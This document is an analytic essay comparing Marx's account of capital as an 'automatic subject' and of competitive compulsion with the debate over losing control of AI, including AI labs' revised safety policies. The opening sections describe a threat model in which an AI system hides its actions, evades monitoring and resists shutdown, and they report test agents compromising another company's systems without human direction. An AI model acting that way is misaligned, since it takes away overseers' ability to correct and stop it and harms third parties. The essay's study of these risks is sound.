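# Capital as "automatic subject": impersonal domination as a model for losing control of AI

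## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that capital comes to rule the people whose work produces it. He used the word for value that its owners use to obtain more value through a repeated cycle of hiring, production and sale, not for machines or a pile of money. Nobody designed this process and, on Marx's account, nobody commands it, yet both owners and workers have to do what capital's growth requires to keep their firms or their wages. Marx called value in this motion an "automatic subject". Later readers speak of impersonal domination, meaning that people are subject to social structures or pressures rather than to the will of an identifiable person.

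The idea bears on a current dispute about whether people will lose control of AI systems. Many researchers and officials fear that they will. Some critics answer that AI consists of human labour, human data and machines that companies own, so anyone who fears it as an independent power has mistaken a human product for an alien one. A few cite Marx in support, since he too looked for the owner behind the machine. But Marx also held that human products can rule their makers. If he was right, the critics can't dismiss the fear just by pointing out that AI is a human product.

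### What losing control means

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how much they require. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The definition in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is close to the UN panel's, with "modify" and "shut down" in place of "constrain" and "stop".

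The two definitions differ on how permanent the loss must be. If engineers could not switch off an agent for two weeks but then succeeded, that would fit the UN panel's definition, but it would fit the safety report's only if the recovery was extremely costly. The lower bar is more useful for a comparison with capital. So is a definition that covers multiple systems, because capital is nothing like a single machine. Loss of control will therefore mean that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or many systems acting together.

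Two very different scenarios fit that definition. In the first, a single system seizes control. It hides what it is doing, evades the people monitoring it and resists shutdown. The safety report's chapter on the subject covers cases of this active kind, which would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Such a system would normally be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend.

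In the second picture, companies and governments hand over one decision after another to many AI systems, and each handover makes sense to the people who make it. After some years they can no longer take the decisions back without wrecking whatever has come to depend on them. Every system might still be doing exactly what its owner asked. The safety report mentions this "passive" loss of control only in a footnote, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts it as loss of control, along with a gradual shift of economic, cultural and governmental influence to AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, calls gradual emergence the most likely course, though this is a forecast. The distinction matters because capital resembles the second picture much more than the first, so a reply drawn from Marx could succeed completely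 for gradual loss and have little to offer on sudden seizure.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely either is. In February the safety report recorded wide disagreement among experts and judged that AI systems of the time lacked the abilities loss of control would require. The UN panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI compromised another company's systems with no human directing the individual steps. The brief also gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

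### The objection and the reply

The critics' argument can go by the name of the demystifying objection. In its barest form it runs:

1. AI is a social product. People write the code, produce the data, build the data centres and set the goals, and companies own the result.
2. Talk of autonomous or "rogue" AI hides this.
3. So fear of losing control to AI is misplaced, and the people to worry about are the ones in charge of it.

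Hardly anyone would deny step 1. Some evidence supports step 2. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces how the phrase "human-defined objectives" dropped out of official definitions of AI after 2019. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that human-like conceptions of AI were prevalent and analysis of politics and corporate power was scarce. But these are findings about how people write, and people can describe a real danger in misleading words, so step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Step 3 follows from step 1 only if people can control what they make and own, a premise the objection leaves unstated.

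The Marxian reply goes after that premise.

1. Capital is a social product. It consists of people's work and of their dealings as owners, workers and traders.
2. Capital rules its producers.
3. So being a social product does not make a thing controllable.

This is an argument by counterexample. One case is enough to refute a general premise, and the case need not resemble AI in any other way. The argument therefore supports only a weak conclusion. If the reply works, it shows that human origin doesn't guarantee human control, but not that anyone will lose control of AI. A reader who wants to use capital as a *model* of how that could happen has to show that capital and AI are substantially alike.

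Step 2 is also ambiguous. "Rules" is a figure of speech meaning that people must act as the growth of capital requires or lose their livelihood, but the step doesn't specify which people. If the claim is only that workers must obey capitalists, then some humans control others, which is what the demystifying critics say about AI. The counterexample works only if capitalists must also act as the growth of capital requires.

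A critic can also drop the general premise and argue from a particular case. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* when they add that there is no evidence that the OpenAI agents were uncontrollable. That is a factual claim about specific machines and the company that ran them, and Marx's work could not settle it.

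The rest of the report mostly tests step 2 of the reply. The next three sections cover the automatic subject, how competition compels firms, and the historian Moishe Postone's stronger theory, in which labour time dominates people. Two more examine whether capital is a subject or only looks like one, and whether there can be domination without a dominator. The section on exposing a system's human origins tests the second step and the unstated premise of the objection, and the section after it tests how far the reply's conclusion applies to AI. Step 1 of the reply looks like the safest line in either argument, but the section on whether capital could keep growing without people tests it too.

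### Marx's terms, with a jumper

The *use-value* of a woollen jumper is its usefulness in keeping someone warm. Its *exchange-value* is the ratio in which it trades against other things, such as one jumper for four paperbacks. In a money economy, that ratio takes the form of a price, say £40. Marx argued that jumpers and paperbacks can trade in definite proportions because both are products of labour. *Value*, in his sense, is the social worth of a commodity, and the labour time normally needed to make it sets the amount.

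The labour in question is what Marx called *abstract labour*, meaning labour counted as a quantity of human effort, whatever its kind. Shearing a sheep and proofreading a novel are different activities, but once their products sell for money, people in effect treat them as larger or smaller amounts of the same thing.

In Marx's account, a product's value depends on the *socially necessary labour time*, the time needed to make it with the average skill and methods of the day, rather than the hours its maker actually worked. His own example was the English hand-loom weaver. When power looms roughly halved the labour needed to weave cloth, an hour of the weaver's work came to count as half an hour. Similarly, suppose a jumper takes 2 hours with current machinery, including the work that went into the wool and the wear on the machines. If someone knits an identical jumper by hand in 20 hours,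 her 20 hours count as 2, and her jumper is worth no more than the others. No employer or official has told her to speed up. She learns of the standard from what buyers will pay. At £40 a jumper, she earns £2 an hour before paying for wool.

*Commodity fetishism* is Marx's term for the way social relations between people take the form of properties of things and relations between things. A shopper reads £40 on a jumper's label much as she reads the size, as if the price were simply a fact about the jumper. But the price reflects a relation between her own work, which earned the £40, and the work of farmers and machine operators she will never meet. Marx did not think this was a simple mistake that a good explanation would correct. Where people have access to each other's work only through buying and selling, the jumper really does have a price, and a shopper who understands Marx's account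 still pays £40.

### Who reads Marx this way

Many Marxists don't read *Capital* as an account of impersonal domination. On an older and more familiar reading, it explains how one class exploits another, and the value theory in its opening chapters improves on that of the English economist David Ricardo. From the 1960s a group in West Germany, including Hans-Georg Backhaus, Helmut Reichelt and Alfred Schmidt, all pupils of the Frankfurt philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, argued that this reading missed Marx's question. Ricardo had asked how much labour a product contains. Marx also asked why labour appears as the value of a thing at all, and why that value needs money to express it. Interpretations that start from the social forms of commodity, money and capital are called value-form readings. Postone's *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) is close to them, though he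 developed his own theory of what dominates people. The reply to the demystifying objection relies on these readings, so it is much less useful to a Marxist who thinks that capitalists as a class are firmly in charge.

### The standing of the labour theory of value

Most economists have rejected the labour theory of value since the late nineteenth century. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras explained prices by how much buyers want one more unit of a good and how scarce it is, with labour as one scarce input among several. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk then objected that Marx's opening step had no good reason to single out labour as what jumpers and paperbacks have in common, since both are also wanted and scarce.

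The theory also has an internal difficulty. In an example with all figures in hours of labour, two firms each lay out 100, and workers in both work twice the hours that their wages represent.

| | Equipment and materials | Wages | Hours worked | Value of product | Profit if sold at value | Price at equal profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 120 | 20% | 150 |
| Firm B | 20 | 80 | 160 | 180 | 80% | 150 |

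If goods sold at their values, firm B would earn four times the return of firm A on the same outlay. Investors would move their money from A's line of business to B's until the returns evened out at 50%, and then both products would sell for 150, although one embodies 120 hours and the other 180. So competition pulls prices away from labour values. Marx knew this, and answered in the third volume that the totals still match (120 + 180 = 150 + 150) and that competition only redistributes what labour has created. Critics pointed out that he had left equipment and wages at their old values, although firms have to pay for both at the new prices. Once one corrects for that, total price can equal total value, or total profit can equal total unpaid labour, but in general not both. Ian Steedman concluded in *Marx after Sraffa* (1977) that labour values add nothing, because one can calculate prices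 and the profit rate directly from the methods of production and the real wage.

The theory still has defenders. Some, including Anwar Shaikh, have found that the total prices of whole industries closely track the labour in them. Andrew Kliman, who also defends Marx, attributed much of that correlation to the fact that big industries have big totals of everything. Value-form readers mostly argue instead that Marx was never trying to predict prices, since labour becomes comparable only when its products sell. The arithmetic above therefore doesn't refute their version, but price data could count against very little in it, which should make a reader more cautious about it.

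### What depends on it

Rejecting the labour theory damages the reply less than it might seem. Step 2 needs owners who cannot do as they like, and competition constrains owners however prices are set. If rival knitwear firms install a machine that halves their costs, a firm that keeps the old one loses its customers, whatever its owner thinks of the machine. An economist who rejects Marx can accept this. Competition by itself supports only a limited claim, though, because all the firms together, or a legislature acting on all of them, might still lift the pressure that binds each firm. Marx wrote a long chapter about laws that did this for the length of the working day.

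Other claims need labour in particular. If labour time does not set the standard that producers have to meet, then Postone's theory is wrong about what dominates them, even if costs dominate them just as harshly. Marx's claim that profit comes only from the unpaid part of workers' hours also depends on labour, as does its implication that an economy without workers could produce no value and therefore no capital. It is less clear whether the idea of the automatic subject needs labour. Describing capital as one thing that stays itself while it turns from money into goods and back into more money requires some quantity that persists through the changes. Marx thought this quantity was labour time, but a firm's accountant can use an amount in pounds.

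## How money that seeks more money becomes an "automatic subject"

Marx opens Chapter 4 of *Capital Volume One* by comparing two ways of trading. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity, and calls it selling in order to buy. A merchant buys 2,000 lbs of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. This is M–C–M, or buying in order to sell.

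The two sequences differ only in the order of their one purchase and one sale, but that order affects what happens to the money. The peasant spends his. If he sells corn for £3 and spends it on clothes, he can get another £3 only by selling more corn. The merchant, in Marx's terms, merely advances his £100. He parts with it because he expects to get it back through a sale, and if no sale follows, the operation has failed.

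The two sequences also end differently. The clothes drop out of trade and the peasant wears them. He has exchanged one kind of thing for another, so the exchange makes sense even if the corn and the clothes are worth exactly the same. The merchant starts with money and finishes with money, and one pound is as good as another. Turning £100 into cotton and the cotton back into £100 would be pointless, and riskier than keeping the money in a box. The only worthwhile difference between the start and the finish is one of amount, so the full formula is:

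M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM

In the cotton example, M is £100, ΔM is £10 and M′ is £110. Marx calls the increase *surplus-value*, and money becomes capital by going through this movement.

### Why £110 is no place to stop

The peasant's need for clothes, which lies outside trade, limits his circuit, but the merchant's circuit has no such limit. His £110 is a finite sum of money, just as his £100 was, so if he had a reason to turn £100 into £110, he has the same reason to turn £110 into £121. He can stop by spending the £110 on a horse or burying it in the garden, but then it is no longer capital as Marx defines the word, and the buried money would not grow. Marx credits the contrast to Aristotle, who distinguished household management, which needs only enough goods for a good life, from a kind of money-making that has no limit.

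This argument is conditional. If someone aims at increasing value, no particular sum will count as enough. It doesn't follow that anyone has to have that aim, or keep it.

It also doesn't follow that capital grows from one round to the next. Suppose the merchant makes £10 each time and spends it on dinners. He can repeat M–C–M′ for the rest of his life with the same £100, whereas a merchant who reinvested all his profit at 10 per cent would have about £259 after ten rounds. Marx treats the second merchant as the normal case. The £100 and the £10 merge at once, he writes, into a single £110 that is ready to start again. He supports this with a footnote quoting his collaborator Friedrich Engels, who had observed in 1844 that in practice profit immediately becomes capital. Engels was describing how people do business, which the formula alone doesn't guarantee. Competition might make reinvestment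 necessary, but Marx has not yet introduced competition at this stage of the book. The capitalist appears only as "capital personified", a person whose aims match the requirements of the circuit.

### The sentence and its translations

The peasant uses money once, as a means of exchange. In the merchant's circuit, Marx argues, money and cotton are two forms of the same thing, value, which exists first as £100, then as 2,000 lbs of cotton, then as £110. Value is preserved as it changes form, and so becomes what Marx calls, in the German, an *automatisches Subjekt*, an automatic subject. Value must also be expressed in money for us to see that it is still the same value and how much it has grown, because £100 can't be subtracted from a quantity of cotton.

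Both words in "automatic subject" can mislead an English reader. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, argues that by "automatic" Marx meant something that can move itself, not a mechanism that responds passively to a push from outside. A vending machine, which does the same thing whenever someone puts a coin in, is a mechanism of the second kind. Bensch, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“*, traces "subject" to the philosopher Hegel, for whom it is something active that keeps itself going by taking hold of other things and transforming or consuming them. A subject in this sense doesn't have to be a person with thoughts and experiences. An animal that stays alive by eating is a rough example.

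In the first English translation (1887), Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling avoided the noun "subject" and wrote that value "assumes an automatically active character". Marx used *Subjekt* twice more in the next few sentences, and both times they wrote "active factor". Someone could read their whole chapter without learning that Marx had called value a subject. Ben Fowkes (1976) and Paul Reitter (2024) both translate the phrase as "automatic subject", and *Mind Control Without Controller* (Degen, 2026) quotes Reitter's version. The German phrase is in all three editions the translators used (the second for Reitter, the third for Moore and Aveling, and the fourth for Fowkes), so changes in the German do not explain the difference.

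The French edition is more puzzling, because Marx revised it himself. Joseph Roy's translation appeared in instalments between 1872 and 1875, and Association Culturelle Joseph Jacquemotte's *Marx, à mesure* (2024) reprints the chapter. In the French, value presents itself as a *substance automatique* (automatic substance) with a life of its own, and the word "subject" is gone. A few lines later, value only *seems* to have acquired (*semble avoir acquis*) the "occult quality" of adding value to itself, whereas in the German and the 1887 English it has acquired it.

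The evidence is too thin to conclude that Marx had second thoughts about calling value a subject. Roy's manuscript is missing, so it is often impossible to tell Marx's changes from Roy's wording, as Reitter and his co-editor Paul North pointed out in an interview with e-flux (2024). Marx told French readers that the edition had a scientific value of its own, but Engels, who used Marx's notes on the French text when he prepared the third German edition, kept the word "subject".

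### Describing or mocking?

Marx surrounds the sentence with jokes. He writes that value brings forth living offspring, or at least lays golden eggs. He also writes that value distinguishes its original £100 from its new £10 as God the Father distinguishes himself from God the Son, though both are the same age, because the £100 becomes capital only by producing the £10. He could still be serious, since he habitually mixed rigorous argument with sarcasm, as Fineschi (2026) observes in *Notes on the Translation of Some Specialist Marxist Terms*.

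The term "occult quality" comes from medieval philosophers, who used it for a hidden power that accounts for some visible effect. By the seventeenth century, their critics had made it a byword for empty explanation. Molière's comic doctor, for example, explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The statement that value adds value to itself because it is value has the same form. Marx also attributes the phrase "money which begets money" to the Mercantilists, early writers on trade, and in the chapter's last sentence he restricts the formula to capital "as it appears prima facie within the sphere of circulation".

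In *Automatski subjekt*, a 2001 lecture, Behre and Rakowitz argue that Marx introduced the automatic subject in order to destroy it. They say that anyone who accepts it as an adequate description might as well stop reading there, since all that would be left is to marvel at capital as believers marvel at God. The German editions give them some support, because chapters 4, 5 and 6 of most English versions are three parts of a single chapter in the German. The passage therefore comes near the start of an argument that concludes later.

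Bensch, by contrast, thinks Marx chose the words "substance" and "subject" deliberately and meant them literally. Capital consists of surplus-value that people have reinvested to obtain more surplus-value. Surplus-value is therefore both the result of capital and its starting condition, and Bensch thinks "self-moving substance" is the right name for something with that structure.

Marx ridicules the idea that value grows *because it is value*, and he refutes it within two chapters, but the circuit itself is real. Money does come back enlarged, and merchants do send it out again, whether or not anyone can explain where the extra £10 came from. Fineschi describes a distinction in Marx's German that fits this well. *Erscheinung* is the form in which something really and necessarily appears, while *Schein* is the false impression people get when they take that form to be all there is. On this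 reading, self-expanding value is a real appearance, and the error is to treat it as its own explanation. Whether value understood this way should still be called a "subject" is a separate dispute, which can't be settled by Marx's tone.

### Where the extra £10 comes from

In chapter 5 Marx tries to explain the increase by buying and selling, and fails. If everyone trades goods at their values, nobody gains. If every seller adds 10 per cent, each merchant loses as a buyer what he gained as a seller. Marx also considers a clever trader, A, who gives B wine worth £40 for corn worth £50. A gains £10 and B loses £10, but together they still have £90. Behre and Rakowitz quote his conclusion that the capitalist class of a country, taken as a whole, cannot cheat itself. The cotton merchant's £10 may be a real profit, but a gain at someone else's expense can't explain how capital in general grows.

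Marx needed a commodity that a capitalist can buy at its full value and that creates more value when used. In chapter 6 he identifies it as *labour-power*, a person's capacity to work, sold for a set time. People regularly sell it when they are legally free to do so and don't own the means to produce for themselves. Its value is the labour time it takes to produce the worker's food, housing and other necessities.

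In chapter 7, Marx gives the example of a cotton spinner. Her daily necessities take 6 hours to produce, and 6 hours of labour correspond to 3 shillings, so a day of her labour-power is worth 3 shillings. The question is how long she works for those 3 shillings.

| | She works 6 hours | She works 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s | 20s |
| Wear on the spindle | 2s | 4s |
| Her wage for the day | 3s | 3s |
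| **Employer's outlay** | **15s** | **27s** |
| Value her work adds | 3s | 6s |
| **Value of the yarn** | **15s** | **30s** |
| Surplus-value | 0 | 3s |

If the spinner stops after 6 hours, her employer only gets back what he laid out. But he has paid for the whole day, so he keeps her spinning for 12 hours, and the 27 shillings he lays out become 30. Nobody has cheated anybody, since the cotton, the labour-power and the yarn all sold at their values. The spinner's own circuit is the same as the peasant's. As Harry Cleaver notes in his study guide *The General Formula for Capital*, the worker sells labour-power for money and spends the money on what she needs to live. She spends the same 3 shillings that her employer advances.

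The fuller formula is therefore M–C…P…C′–M′, where P stands for production and C′ for a product worth more than the goods and labour-power used to make it. The short version, M–C–M′, leaves out production, which Marx considers the only stage at which value grows. Behre and Rakowitz cite a later passage of the same volume in which he explains capital's self-expansion entirely by its command over other people's unpaid labour.

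This account faces a specific objection beyond the general doubts about the labour theory of value. In 1982 the economist John Roemer showed that the same accounting works with inputs other than labour. Suppose all production needs some electricity, and we measure each product by the electricity used to make it, directly and indirectly. If the economy is profitable, making a unit of electricity takes less than a unit of electricity. By Marx's reasoning, electricity would then be an exploited input and a source of profit. Marxists can answer that workers, unlike power stations, can resist a longer working day. That is a good reason to think labour is politically special, but it doesn't show that labour alone creates value.

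A weaker claim, which needs no theory of value, is that capital's "self-expansion" depends on something outside the money and the goods. As long as spinning requires people, an owner who wants yarn from his cotton has to hire someone to spin it. The process depends on the spinner's work, but she does not control it and has no say over what her employer does with the 30 shillings.

Cleaver goes further. In *The General Formula for Capital*, he complains that Marx fell back into Hegelian language when he wrote of value's self-expansion, and that this language makes a relationship look like a thing that acts on its own. Cleaver argues that the imposition of work and the struggle over it are what really expand. If he is right, "automatic" is a poor word for capital's growth, because each round depends on a conflict that employers might lose. The table partly supports him, since the surplus-value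 would have been zero if the spinner and her colleagues had been able to insist on a 6-hour day at the same wage.

### Money without the cotton

In the third volume Marx turned to lending. Suppose the owner of £100 lends it for a year at 5 per cent to a cotton manufacturer, who buys materials, hires spinners and sells the yarn for £110. The manufacturer repays £105 and keeps £5. His circuit still runs through cotton and labour, but for the lender it has shrunk to M–M′, in which £100 becomes £105. As Degen explains, the process that produced the increase has dropped out, and money seems to multiply by itself.

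Marx called this the "automatic fetish". He wrote that yielding interest seems to be a property of money, much as bearing pears is a property of pear trees. As with the price on the jumper, this appearance is not a simple mistake. The lender's contract entitles him to £105 even if the manufacturer makes a loss, and he can collect it without learning what the borrower does for a living.

"Automatic subject", in the first volume, and "automatic fetish", in the third, describe different circuits. The first circuit, M–C–M′, includes a commodity, and asking which commodity could bring about the increase leads to labour-power, whereas the second, M–M′, gives no such clue. The later phrase is probably not a correction of the earlier one, since Marx had drafted the third volume before he finished the first. He never completed the third volume. Engels put it together from the drafts and published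 it in 1894, and O'Brien and Best mention in *The Perceptual Physics of Capital* that scholars still argue about his editing.

Marx's favourite target here was Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer on public debt. Price calculated that a penny lent at 5 per cent compound interest at the birth of Christ would have grown by his own day into more gold than 150 million earths made of solid gold. At simple interest it would have come to 7 shillings and 4½ pence. The sums are roughly right, but Marx objected that Price had treated capital as a number that increases by itself. Workers have to produce the goods that pay the interest, and there are only so many workers and so many hours in their day. Nor can all owners of capital live by lending. Marx pointed out that if too many tried, the rate of interest would collapse, because too few people would be left to borrow the money and use it in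 production.

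## How competition compels individual firms

Nothing in the formula M–C–M′ stops the cotton merchant from spending his £10 profit on dinners every year and staying in business for life. Marx explained the pressure to reinvest later in the book, in chapter 24, where he wrote that competition compels a capitalist to keep extending his capital merely to preserve it. If other merchants reinvest their profits, buy in larger lots and undercut him, the merchant who spends his profits on dinners will soon stop making any.

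Marx treated the owner as a *personification* of capital, and explained in the preface to *Capital* that he dealt with individuals only as far as they fill economic roles. He wrote that he was less inclined than anyone to hold them responsible for the social relations that had made them what they were. An owner doesn't have to be greedy to fill this role. He can be indifferent to money and give his dividends to a hospital, but he can't run a factory for long at much higher costs than his rivals. He has to cut those costs or lose the business, and whoever takes it over faces the same prices.

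### From 12 articles a day to 24

Marx gives an example in chapter 12, using old British money, with 12 pence (d) to the shilling (s). Workers in a trade each make 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up 6d of materials and tools. The day's labour adds 6s of value, or 6d an article, so an article is worth 12d. Wages are 5s a day, and the owner keeps the remaining 1s.

One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same 12 hours. In Marx's theory the day's labour still adds only 6s, now spread over twice as many articles, so each contains 6d + 3d = 9d of value. But its value on the market stays at 12d, because that depends on the normal method, which everyone else still uses. To find buyers for twice the output, he has to cut his price, and Marx has him charge 10d, which is still above 9d.

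| Per day | Everyone on the old method, price 12d | Innovator, price 10d | Rival still on the old method, price 10d | Everyone on the new method, price 9d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Sales | 12s | 20s | 10s | 18s |
| Materials and tools | 6s | 12s | 6s | 12s |
| Wages | 5s | 5s | 5s | 5s |
| **Left for the owner** | **1s** | **3s** | **−1s** | **1s** |

Marx worked out the first two cases, and the other two apply his figures to what he says happens next. The innovator triples his daily profit. His rival spends 11d on each article, so he loses money once the price drops below that, and he has to copy the new method or close. When everyone has copied it, the price falls to 9d and all the owners, including the innovator, are back to a profit of 1s a day. None of them can return to the old method, because it would now lose 2s a day.

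As with the knitwear firms, the difference between the rival's cost of 11d an article and the innovator's 8½d is enough to ruin the rival, whether or not labour sets prices. Without the labour theory, only the final price of 9d is in doubt, and it would settle wherever it covers costs and an ordinary return. The pressure also depends on rivals being able to obtain the new method and buyers being willing to switch for a lower price. Patents and cartels weaken it.

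The innovator saw a chance to make more money and could have ignored it, but his rivals have to follow him or go under. Marx accordingly writes that the innovator has a "motive", while a "coercive law of competition" forces the others to adopt the method. Competition therefore explains the spread of a new method better than its introduction. The innovator may well act because he fears that someone else will move first, but then his behaviour depends on what he believes about his rivals, and he could be wrong about them.

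The example also has a wider effect. Suppose the articles are shirts. Cheaper shirts make it cheaper to keep a worker clothed, and so, in Marx's theory, they reduce the value of labour-power. If that value fell from 5s a day to 3s, and wages fell with it, an employer in any trade would keep 3s a day instead of 1s. Marx points out that the man who cheapened the shirts need not have aimed at this. He wanted to sell more shirts, yet the gain to employers as a class looks planned from outside. Wages don't always follow the cost of living down, however, and if workers can hold on to their 5s, they can buy more shirts.

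Marx thought the pressure came from capital's own tendency to grow, which individual owners experience through competition. He compared the behaviour of competing firms to the apparent motions of the planets, which an astronomer can explain only by knowing their real motions. But the claim that owners *must* serve that growth rests on competition alone. A monopolist would have no competitors to ruin him if he stopped growing, even if he wanted to grow just as much.

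### The potters who asked for a law

Marx's best evidence that competition compels firms is a petition he describes in his chapter on the working day. Early in 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment" to limit children's working hours. The owners wrote that they deplored the evils of the trade but could not prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". A pottery that shortened children's hours on its own would have paid more to make each plate than its competitors did, whereas a law would raise costs for all of them.

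The potters had reason to distrust a voluntary agreement. Marx later added a case from the cotton town of Blackburn, where mill owners agreed to work shorter hours for a fixed period ending around November 1871. The richer firms used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

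By 1863 the potters could also see how a law operated in other trades. Parliament had passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without voting any money to enforce them, and employers ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833, which covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills, provided for inspectors. It banned most work by children under 9, and limited those under 13 to 8 hours a day and those under 18 to 12. Mill owners soon evaded these limits. The law let them start and stop each child's work at any time within a 15-hour factory day, so inspectors could rarely prove how long a particular child had worked. Parliament tightened the rules in 1844, 1847 and 1850, and in 1864 it extended the Acts to the potteries.

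If we believe the potters, the good intentions of individual owners were not enough, but people acting through Parliament did regain some control. Parliament did not extend these laws to the potteries until 62 years after the first one passed. Most of the pressure came from workers, who could not simply refuse long hours because they lived on their wages. Most factory owners fought the Acts.

The Acts brought real but limited gains. Marx reported that, by all medical accounts, the health of workers under the Acts had greatly improved. Yet in an 1861 report he cites, lung disease killed 708 of every 100,000 men in Blackburn, where the Acts had applied for decades, compared with 305 in healthy farming districts. The figure was 721 in Stoke-upon-Trent, a pottery town that the Acts did not yet cover. Marx observed in a later chapter that owners who could no longer lengthen the day competed instead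 by running their machines faster and giving each worker more of them to mind.

A firm can have a selfish reason for wanting a law and still be right that it can't afford to act alone. The potters may have had such a reason, since they were large firms and a new rule often hurts small rivals more. The economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that the Act of 1833 favoured owners of big steam-powered mills over owners of water mills, who needed long days to make up for time lost when the rivers ran low. Perhaps Wedgwood had a similar advantage in mind. The small employers of Blackburn certainly backed shorter hours for selfish reasons.

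### The same argument from AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. As GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally" because of a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

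This is very close to the Staffordshire petition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI had made a similar provision ten months earlier in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise.

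The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix that tied the company's delays to its rivals. Anthropic promises that once its models are highly capable, it will hold back as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes no such promise for the situation it is worried about, in which careless rivals are close behind.

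The revision fits Marx's mechanism less closely than the quotations suggest. The potters were describing evils that already existed in their factories, whereas Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said that it had put its most recent level of safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It attributed the change to the difficulty of meeting later requirements alone, a political climate hostile to regulation, and capability thresholds that had proved hard to measure. The person who led the rewrite gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum: some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

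Companies also loosen their pledges without mentioning competitors. In May 2025, the month it first applied that level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the models did not warrant that protection.

Anthropic had advocated AI regulation for years, and in the autumn of 2026 it also called for slower development. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers of AI more acute. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, a step it could take alone. The next step, common limits on the speed of progress, requires other firms to join. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging"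 without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back output. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The same day OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected these appeals in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* and noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

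But they also mentioned that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. So a single firm can slow down, at least a little. Anthropic (2026) had already stated in April, on its policy's update page, that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. When companies claim that they "cannot" slow down alone, they must mean that they can't afford to do so for long. Marx's rival on the old method could put his loss at a shilling a day, but it is much less clear what six weeks cost Anthropic, or how much longer it could have waited.

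### Other reasons to race

A company that wanted to race for its own reasons would also blame its rivals, so statements like these alone can't establish that competition is the cause.

Ambition, rather than competition, could explain why companies race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale. A company driven by ambition should go just as fast when no rival is near. Anthropic has promised to slow down in that case, so its behaviour with a clear lead would be a good test of whether ambition drives it.

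Marx answered this explanation in chapter 12, where he wrote that the laws of competition reach the individual capitalist's mind as the "directing motives of his operations". On this view, ambition is how the pressure feels to the person under it. That is plausible for some executives, since people who don't care about winning rarely end up running the leading company. But if reluctant and eager executives both count as evidence of compulsion, it is hard to see what could count against the argument.

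Belief in the technology could also drive the race. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that declining to build it would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Someone who believes this has a reason to build AI quickly even if it makes no money. The argument for dropping the pause also relies partly on belief. A potter who falls too far behind goes bankrupt, whereas Anthropic fears, among other things, that responsible developers who fall behind would lose their ability to do safety research. That loss matters much more to someone who thinks the world needs those developers at the front.

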